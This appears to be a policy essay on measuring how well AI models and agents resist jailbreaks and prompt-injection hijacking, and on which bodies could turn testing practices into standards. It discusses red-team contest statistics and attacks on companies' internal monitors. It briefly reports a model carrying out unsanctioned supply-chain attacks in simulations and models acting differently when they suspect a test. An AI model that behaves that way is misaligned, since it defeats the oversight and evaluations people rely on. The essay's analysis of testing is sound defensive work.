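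A single definition of a successful attack will not suit every reader, so testers could count each stage of an attack separately. For an email agent, they could report how often the agent started to follow a hidden instruction, how often it completed the harmful action, and how often the user saw no sign of it. A company worried mainly about stolen files could then use the second number and ignore the third.

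The choice of tasks also affects the score. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a graphical interface and 8.9% when it used tools. A contest with more graphical scenarios would have made the model look worse.

NIST drew a similar distinction in AI 800-3, published in February 2026. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) explains that a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and that the two need different calculations. NIST recommends statistical models that can account for differences between questions as well as between AI models.

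The contest's attack success rate against agents with tools was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because participants made so many attempts, but those attempts covered only 18 scenarios, and another 18 could easily have produced a rate outside it. For a customer whose agent does something else, the rate is much less certain than the interval implies.

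### How many attempts the attacker gets

The table gives the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k. The values of p are the lowest and highest success rates in the contest, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Attempts | Chance of a success at 0.5% | Chance of a success at 8.5% | Second chance ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
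| 10 | 5% | 59% | 12 |
| 100 | 39% | nearly 100% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 99% | nearly 100% | 1 |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 8 attempts on the weaker model and 139 on the stronger one. This difference matters if the company bans attackers after 20 suspicious messages, but it gives little protection if they can try thousands of times unnoticed. A tester who reports only one row of the table therefore affects, perhaps unintentionally, how different the models appear.

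Real attempts are not independent, partly because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Participants hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. If the model was equally vulnerable in those 13 and completely safe in the other 24, and participants spread their attempts evenly, about 1.4% of attempts in the vulnerable scenarios would succeed. An attacker who picked a scenario at random and made 100 attempts at it would then succeed about 27% of the time, instead of the 39% the formula gives. After 1,000 attempts the chance would be only 35%, instead of the formula's 99%, because the model would be completely safe in nearly two-thirds of the scenarios.

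Learning has the opposite effect. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt and could revise the attack, so a failure could make the next attempt more likely to succeed. For several models, successes rose faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. An attacker who starts with one of those strategies would succeed much more often than the average rate.

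Testers therefore need to directly measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and state whether the attacker could change the attack between attempts. NAAIMES warns that the number of attempts affects "pass@k", a score that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts works. It asks evaluators to choose a scoring method that fits their purpose and to document it, but it doesn't specify a value for k. Pass@k suits most security tests because one success may be all an attacker needs.

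The contest's rates also can't be compared with the 50% that OpenAI reported for CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. The 50% is how often one finished attack worked, while the contest's rates include all the failed attempts made while developing an attack. Suppose a team fails 500 times while developing an attack, and the finished version then works in 20 of 40 trials. Its success rate is 50%, but the contest's method would give 20 out of 540, or 3.7%.

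Gray Swan's reruns of successful attacks allow a somewhat closer comparison. At least half of the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 succeeded again. The model's attack success rate can therefore be 0.5% or at least 50%, depending on whether the tester counts drafts or finished attacks. Even the higher rate would not be comparable with ChatGPT Agent's, because CAISI attacked a whole product and also exploited software flaws.

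### What the testers know and how good they are

A tester who has read the design of a filter is likely to beat it sooner than one who is guessing, so a report has to state what the testers could see and change. NIST proposed some common terms for this in November 2026, in a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) says the terms are meant to inform other standards and practice guides. The draft concentrates on agents, so it covers some of what the network's document leaves out, but it doesn't prescribe how much access testers should get.

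OpenAI's recent agreements with outside assessors show how the parties can settle access and disclosure in advance. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four organisations to work inside it. Their access depends on what each evaluation needs and can include source code, training data and monitoring systems. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have a team of six there for four months, and its reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

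The blog's author complains that this falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. Apollo will also study whether models might work against their developers, rather than trying to break in. But the disclosure terms would suit a security test well, because readers would at least learn where the gaps were.

Skill is harder to specify than hours or qualifications, and one gifted attacker may achieve more than ten competent ones. Dziemian and colleagues think that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and in four of those groups a single participant had written every attack. The number of participants, 464, is therefore a poor measure of how many people could have found the most widely applicable attacks.

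Testers could measure a team's skill by planting known weaknesses in a practice system and counting how many the team finds. If a team finds four out of ten, a clean report from it is weak evidence that a system is secure, because the team would probably miss most real flaws of a similar kind. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones and be replaced as teams learned what to look for. Automated attackers need a similar test, and testers should record the attacker's version and computing budget, since both can change the result.

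### Which safeguards are on

NAAIMES asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on or off, to justify the choice, and to describe any attempt to get past them. That is enough for a simple capability test. But a finished product may have several filters, a monitor that can ban accounts, and a rule that passes some requests to an older model, so "safeguards on" could describe many different systems.

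The most informative approach is to run the same attacks on the model alone and on the product as customers receive it. If attacks succeed 30% of the time on the model and 3% on the product, the safeguards stop nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. A business that builds its own product on the same model would need the 30% figure, because it may not get those safeguards.

After years of joint tests, evaluators still have no settled method for testing whole products. The network's members agreed that evaluators should test complete systems. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists how to do so as an open question. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute contributed a post recommending realistic test environments and measures of how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

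Some settings other than safeguards also affect security. In Gray Swan's reruns, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 30% of the time when it could reason before acting and 35% when it could not. The company that hosts a model can also change the model's behaviour, for example by storing the weights less precisely to save money. NAAIMES therefore recommends recording the host and the settings, and checking a small sample of results against published scores before the full test.

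### How serious a success is

A common test method would have to measure severity as well as success rate, because a rare theft of data can matter more than a frequent unwanted email, as CAISI's 2025 hijacking study pointed out. NAAIMES gives worst-case statistics as an example of a suitable measure for assessing risk, but it provides no scale for comparing different kinds of harm. The American agencies behind the ten incident practices have also left severity scores for later.

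A severity scale for hijacking could start with what the attacker gained, whether anyone could reverse the damage, and how many users had the same exposure. Testers can observe most of this. The severity of a jailbreak is much harder to judge because a jailbreak produces only text, which may be wrong or may repeat something anyone could find with a search engine.

Human uplift studies address this problem by measuring whether people do a task better with a model than with what they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. Researchers usually assign people to the two groups at random, so that the groups are otherwise alike. Suppose 45 of 100 novices complete a laboratory planning task with a jailbroken model, and 30 of 100 complete it with a search engine. The uplift is 15 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points, so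 the model might have made almost no difference or nearly doubled the success rate.

CAISSI's November draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift studies. Testers could not run one on every jailbreak, because recruiting hundreds of people takes too long when a developer needs to repair a safeguard within a week. But a few good studies could show which kinds of answers help novices, and testers could turn the results into a scoring guide for routine use.

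### How long a result lasts

A test result describes a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards, on a particular date. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators record the model's version and number versions of the test as software versions are numbered, with a change in the first digit marking a significant design change. These records show whether two scores came from the same test, but not when a score has become too old to rely on.

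A common method could specify which events require a new test, such as a change to the weights, the safeguards or the tools an agent can use. Testers could start by rerunning the old attacks, which takes little work and shows whether an update has reopened an old weakness. They would then need new attacks written for the new version. The rules would also need a threshold, so that a small change, such as a corrected spelling in the agent's menu, does not trigger months of work. Developers would have a reason to argue that most changes fall below it.

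A result can also go out of date even when the product stays the same. Claude Opus 5 withstood most attempts by an older version of Gray Swan's automated attacker but very few by a newer one. A result therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of events. Six months might be reasonable for a chatbot but too long for an agent that can spend money. No good public evidence yet supports a particular period.

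Results may not hold even on the day of the test if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any suspicion the model expresses and discuss how it might have affected the result. It also warns that a model may suspect a test without saying so. This is a serious limitation, particularly for agents, and nobody has a reliable way to correct for it.

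### Fixed tests and free attack

The main argument for a fixed test is that if every developer faces the same attacks under the same conditions, customers can compare products and governments can see whether models are improving. Raconteur, a British business publication, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly objected to the differences between AISI's methods and those of its American counterpart, though it quoted neither company.

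A common test method also matters for fairness between companies. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI explains that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The pause significantly weakened its competitive position, and it did not know whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. The post is mostly about limits on capability, but the same problem arises in security testing, where a developer that pays for months of expert attacks may publish worse results than a rival that ran an easy test.

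Developers can train their models to pass a known test. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, and NIST began a programme in July 2026 that grades models on data they have not seen. It starts with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But testers who use a secret set of attacks still choose them before seeing the defence, whereas a real attacker studies the defence first and then looks for a way round it.

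Another problem is that using the same attacks on every model may not test them equally. NAAIMES points out that a poorly suited prompt shows little about what a model could do with a better one. It therefore lets evaluators vary the prompts when they want to find a model's best performance, as long as the scoring stays the same. By the same reasoning, an attack may fail against Gemini because it was written for Claude, and that failure would be poor evidence that Gemini is secure.

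Free attack avoids these problems, but its results depend heavily on who does the attacking. If one team breaks a product in five hours and another takes ten to break a different one, the second product may be stronger or the second team may be weaker. A developer could also choose a weak team on purpose. Failing a fixed test is good evidence that a product is weak, but only a determined free attack can give much confidence that it is strong.

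### A standard for procedure and reporting

A standard could specify how testers plan, count and report, and leave them free to choose the attacks. The rules for banks already work roughly this way. NIST has taken a similar approach to evaluation in general in AI 200-2, a draft released in August 2026 that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests".

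Two practices in the network's document would transfer well. One is preregistration, in which evaluators write down the experiments, and even draft the report, before they get access to the model. In a security test, this would stop a tester from relaxing the definition of success after seeing how the attacks went. The other is developing a test on one set of tasks and reporting results only from another. NAAIMES suggests trying things out on two to five tasks, then using 70–80% of the tasks for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final measurement. It calls failing to separate the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. CAISI separated its tasks this way in its 2025 hijacking study.

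The report on a test of an imaginary email agent might then look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 2.3, as sold to customers, with all filters on |
| Success | The agent sends a private file to an outside address |
| Testers | Two software specialists and two model specialists, for 15 working days |
| Access | Design documents, but no live filter scores |
| Trials | 40 tasks kept back for the final measurement, with up to ten attempts at each |
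| Result | Success in 6 tasks on the first attempt, and in 14 within ten attempts |
| Severity | High, because nobody can recall the files |
| Not tested | Calendar access; attacks spread over several conversations |
| Expires | On any change to the model, filters or permissions, or after six months |

A reader learns a good deal from this without learning how to carry out the attack. The success rate is still very uncertain, because 14 successes in only 40 tasks are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 22% and 50%.

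Outsiders couldn't repeat the test from this report alone, which conflicts with the network's principle that others should be able to replicate results. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an ISED post that accompanied the July guidance, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive details such as what they have learned about jailbreaks. A second tester under the same duty of confidentiality could rerun the attacks and publish only whether it had replicated the results. AISI and CAISSI could do this for each other if their governments allowed it.

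The network has not agreed how flexible report templates should be. Too rigid a template would leave no room for the unusual findings that free attack is good at producing, such as two minor flaws that become serious together. But if every entry is optional, companies will leave out the unflattering ones. A reasonable compromise would require every entry in the table, including what the testers did not test, and let testers add other findings.

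The greater danger is that a company follows the procedure perfectly but uses a team that isn't good enough. Its report would meet the standard and give customers false confidence. Planted weaknesses would help expose such a team, and so would a small set of fixed attacks that every tester has to run alongside its own. The fixed attacks would soon stop distinguishing between the best products, but they would still identify weak ones and give readers one number to compare across reports.

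All this costs money, and NAAIMES leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first. In another of the July posts, France's evaluation institute, INESIA, suggests that evaluators work out what decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper if they find something. This is sensible advice for a small company deciding whether to let an agent read its email, but it needs adjusting for security, because a light test may find nothing only because the attackers didn't try very hard.

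## Who could turn shared practices into standards

A test procedure helps other developers only if somebody writes it down, keeps it up to date and gives them a reason to follow it. By late 2026, at least six efforts could do some of this for lessons from joint testing.

| Route | Who writes the text | Who else has a say | What evidence from joint tests can enter | Why a company would comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
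| AISI's programme on technical best practice | AISI, with developers | Other governments and technical bodies | AISI's own results, in general terms | Its own choice |
| NIST's consortium | Members draft; private standards bodies decide | Any organisation that joins | Whatever NIST and the members may disclose | Contracts with customers or government |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | Member companies | Few outsiders | Findings that members pass on privately | They signed it |
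| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | The founding companies | Undecided | Results from outside testers, and perhaps its own | Undecided |
| OpenAI's proposal for international standards | Government institutes and technical bodies | Developers | Results that governments agree to share | Each country would decide |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts chosen by the European Commission | Companies, researchers, campaigners and EU governments | Evaluations that companies report to the EU's AI Office | The AI Act |

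### Government bodies without a mandate

The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced its programme on 12 October 2026, three weeks after the Prime Minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. AISI is particularly worried that risks now emerge while a company is still developing a model, and it calls the practices that would address these risks the most urgent. It wants to work them out with developers and thinks they could later inform formal standards, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

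UK AISI has evidence about the development stage that few others could collect. In July 2026, it described how its staff attacked the internal monitors of frontier AI companies, according to its list of publications. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results could support advice on how to test a monitor, or on which situations to simulate before giving an agent more freedom.

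Such advice already has a legal use. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all require frontier developers to plan for the risks of using their own models internally, as Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A law can require a plan without specifying what a good plan contains, and AISI could advise on that even though it has no power over the companies.

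AISI's lack of a mandate may keep developers candid with it, but also leaves it dependent on their goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests giving AISI's methods more weight through government purchasing. AISI would help set requirements for the testing firms that work on critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service, UKAS, would certify those that met them. The paper also suggests that Inspect, AISI's free testing software, could become the industry standard. Certifying testers suits this field because a competent team stays useful when the models and attacks change. But AISI would need a wider remit, which is a political decision.

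NIST's consortium aims more directly at formal standards. ExecutiveGov lists six task groups from the consortium's 2026 reorganisation. One writes "zero drafts" on testing and evaluation, and another is developing standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. Organisations apply by describing the expertise they would contribute, and NIST planned to accept qualified applicants in the order they applied. Members then sign a cooperative research agreement.

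A standards body can rewrite a zero draft or drop it. Standards bodies usually decide by consensus, which requires that no important group maintain a serious objection. A frontier developer or a company that sells tests could therefore delay or weaken a requirement it disliked.

The ten incident practices show that experience from joint tests can enter NIST's work. The consortium members who commented on them belonged to Task Group 8, according to ExecutiveGov, so the consortium had apparently grown beyond its original six groups. But such guidance doesn't go through a standards body.

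It is hard to tell how much else the consortium has achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it had grown to about 280 members, but that NIST had published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on incidents, who numbered more than 400, recommended common formats for reporting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them. This recommendation is a good candidate for an early draft because agreeing on a reporting form takes less new science than agreeing on how to measure a jailbreak.

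### Bodies that the companies run

The Frontier Model Forum aims to identify best practices and support standards, advance research, and make it easier to share information. In March 2025, it announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. If government testers found a jailbreak in one company's model, that company could warn the other members long before anyone had written a standard.

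Speed and privacy are the agreement's main advantages. A company may tell four or five competitors about a live weakness that they might also have, even if it would never publish the details. But outsiders can't see what the members exchange. The Frontier Model Forum also publishes more general reports, such as *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes emerging practice across the field without saying what any particular company does. The Forum calls that report a snapshot because the science is changing quickly.

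The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

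Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the planned authority would write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, define what the companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, and support outside organisations that test models before release. The planners had not agreed whether the authority should run tests itself. Some thought the American government centre lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

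*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies based the plan on FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Federal law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves its rules. The new authority would have none of this legal backing at first, and nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

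The companies originally wanted federal oversight. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but this stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree within the industry before the government became more involved. The authority may therefore be a first step towards something with legal force, but if it works well enough on its own, it could also become a reason not to legislate.

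### International proposals and binding law

In September 2026, OpenAI called for the United States to lead work on international technical standards. NDTV Profit reported that the standards could cover measuring capabilities, human oversight of automated AI research, and incident reports with common severity levels and thresholds. Much of the proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build their successors. National AI institutes and other technical bodies would develop common tests through existing networks of countries. OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create licences or mandatory reviews before release.

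The proposal could help with incident severity, which the agencies behind the ten practices left for later. It offers less on how to test a product against jailbreaks or hijacking. It may also share a weakness that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found in an earlier OpenAI blueprint for American policy. The blueprint listed obligations, but many of them depended on other work that had to come first. For example, countries can't compare incident reports by severity until they agree on a scale, and they need to see a fair number of real incidents before they can agree on a useful one.

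The EU has already tied its code to a law. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Signing the code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025, gives a company a structured way to show that it complies. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed by August 2025 and Meta had declined, according to AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. A company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

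The code's security commitment requires a company to state which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These attackers must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, which is close to the third of RAND's five security levels. The code also lists protective measures, such as guarding the model weights, limiting employees' access, and having independent outsiders review the company's security, but a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. The code covers jailbreaks separately, under its rules on safety measures for the model itself.

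Fixing the objective while letting the technique improve is a sensible way to write rules for a changing technology. It also leaves a lot to the company's judgement, so two signatories could meet the same objective with defences of very different strength. Formal European standards may eventually take over the code's role, and a company that followed one would then be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. This is the only route in the table where the law already provides a role for a standard.

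Some evidence suggests that legal deadlines change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The laws apparently led companies to write more but did less to make them submit to the outside checks that joint testing provides.

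On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it plans to require security protections from every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules with what the government calls significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide expertise. The government has not published a draft law or a starting date, or defined which companies the rules would cover. The announcement also did not limit how officials could use the information in incident reports, and without such a limit a cautious company may disclose as little as the law allows.

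### Standardising too early or too late

International standards usually encode practices developed over decades, and standards bodies review them every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). Frontier AI doesn't fit that pattern. AISI's director said in *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'* (Hersey, 2025) that nobody should expect mature standards for today's applications while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology.

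AISI's later results strengthen the case for waiting. It found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was speeding up. If each doubling took six months, models would complete tasks 64 times as long by the end of a three-year review cycle. AISI also showed that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changed its measured capability. A standard that fixed those limits in 2024 would have led every compliant tester to underestimate newer models.

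While standards are delayed, each company and government settles into its own way of working. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that New York's law gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California and the EU set deadlines that vary with severity. OpenAI argues that such differences make it harder for countries to compare risks and respond to threats that cross borders. A company may also have to classify the same incident three times before it has finished investigating.

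Voluntary promises can also weaken in the meantime. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety policies for frontier AI, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies by December 2025. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have since walked back or worked around their own commitments, with no external standard to stop them. ARI campaigns for federal rules, so it has a reason to describe the record harshly, but the companies did write these policies and are free to change them.

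Both sides are probably right about different parts of the problem. Terms, report formats and severity levels change slowly, and people gain a lot from agreeing on them early. Lists of attacks and limits on computing go out of date within months. A standard could require testers to use a current list of attacks and leave an institute such as AISI to update it every quarter, without another vote by the standards body. AISI seems to have moved towards a middle position, since it is now developing practices that could later become standards.

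### Industry control

The best argument for letting companies write the rules is that they know the most about their own systems. Some of the failures that joint testing exposed were in filters or settings that no outsider would have known to mention in a standard. Companies also have far more money than the government testers, and they can change a rule in weeks if it turns out to be harmful, while a legislature might take years.

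Frontier developers' knowledge is a reason to consult them, but if they set the standards, they would be deciding how strict their own tests should be. An authority that sets the qualifications for auditors could favour those who ask few awkward questions, even if nobody intended it. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, as Stan reported. A RAND report on the security of frontier developers raises a similar doubt, because companies under competitive pressure have been inconsistent in how they approach their voluntary commitments.

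Finding people who are both expert and independent is hard in such a small field. Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano were reportedly among those discussed as scientific advisers to the new authority, though some of the people on the list had not been approached. Christiano advises the American government's testing centre and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know testing well, but Christiano would have ties to the authority, to one of its founders and to the government centre whose work the authority might duplicate.

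The authority could reduce the conflict by giving outsiders a majority of votes on auditors' qualifications and by publishing the reasons for its decisions. It could also let auditors publish unfavourable findings without a company's consent. None of the reports on the plan mentions such rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

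### Competition law

A standards body brings competitors together to agree on how they will behave, which competition law exists partly to prevent. Safety standards carry this risk too. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to a fire-safety association to vote against approving plastic conduit, and the proposal failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel makers' effort to influence the association's code was not immune from antitrust claims.

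The planned authority could face similar accusations. 李 reports that it would decide which models need evaluation, and that Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be in the first round. If the founders later set a test that open-weight models could not pass, their rivals would question whether the purpose was safety or limiting competition.

Companies can also be too cautious about competition law. If a lawyer forbids engineers to warn a rival about a working attack, customers of both companies are worse off and competition is no stronger. Exchanging details of an attack, or agreeing on how to count successful ones, is fairly easy to defend because it doesn't restrict what anyone sells. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits on capability is closer to such an agreement, whatever its merits for safety.

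Governments could reduce the competition-law risk of cooperation by publishing guidance on what developers may share, or by supervising the body that sets the rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with FINRA. This is another reason the loss of federal oversight matters for the planned authority. There is no well-known case of a competition authority acting against security cooperation between frontier developers, so it is hard to say how much competition law has held them back.

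### National secrecy

In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days. AISI wrote that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Anthropic's decision not to let AISI test that model may therefore have had little to do with AISI itself. Even after access resumed, Narayan, the British AI minister, said that countries relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

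The American government has a serious reason to be cautious about sharing access. A model that is very good at hacking may reveal weaknesses in systems that American agencies use, and each additional institute with access could leak the model or its findings. But if a second institute can't repeat a test, other governments can't tell whether the method works or whether the first team made a mistake.

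*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers three groups that could turn shared practices into standards: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI, a group built around the United States and China, and a globally inclusive group. Close allies could share more sensitive evidence, but a standard they wrote alone might have little influence on Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models.

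Institutes can partly avoid this problem by testing open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. US officials had already told the American centre to stop publishing its own assessments. Nobody needs a developer's permission to test such a model, so institutes in many countries could run the same test on it and find out why their results differed. They could then use the agreed method privately on models they can't share, and publish how they ran the test but not the findings.

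### The cost to small developers

Testing has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's budget. An attack test that costs $500,000 would take 0.05% of a $1 billion budget and 5% of a $10 million one. RAND warns that overly strict security rules could create barriers for small firms and harm American competitiveness. Companies that help write standards also have to pay people to attend meetings for months. Large developers can afford that more easily, so the final standards are likely to suit their way of working.

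Supporters of binding rules reply that the rules can exempt small firms. ARI (2026) proposes federal standards only for a handful of well-resourced developers, with the government providing independent assurance that those developers meet the standards. A developer that complied would also satisfy equivalent or less demanding state requirements, which could save it money. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also expect free software to lower the cost of entering the testing market, because a new firm that uses Inspect doesn't have to build its own system.

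An exemption based on a company's size or budget can miss dangerous models, however. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a frontier model is dangerous enough to need expert attack tests in January, anyone might be able to download an open-weight model with similar hacking skills by the summer. Regulators could base the duty to test on what a model can do, and pay for the tests when a small developer's model crosses the threshold. Before release, the developer would still have to fix whatever the testers found, because it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.
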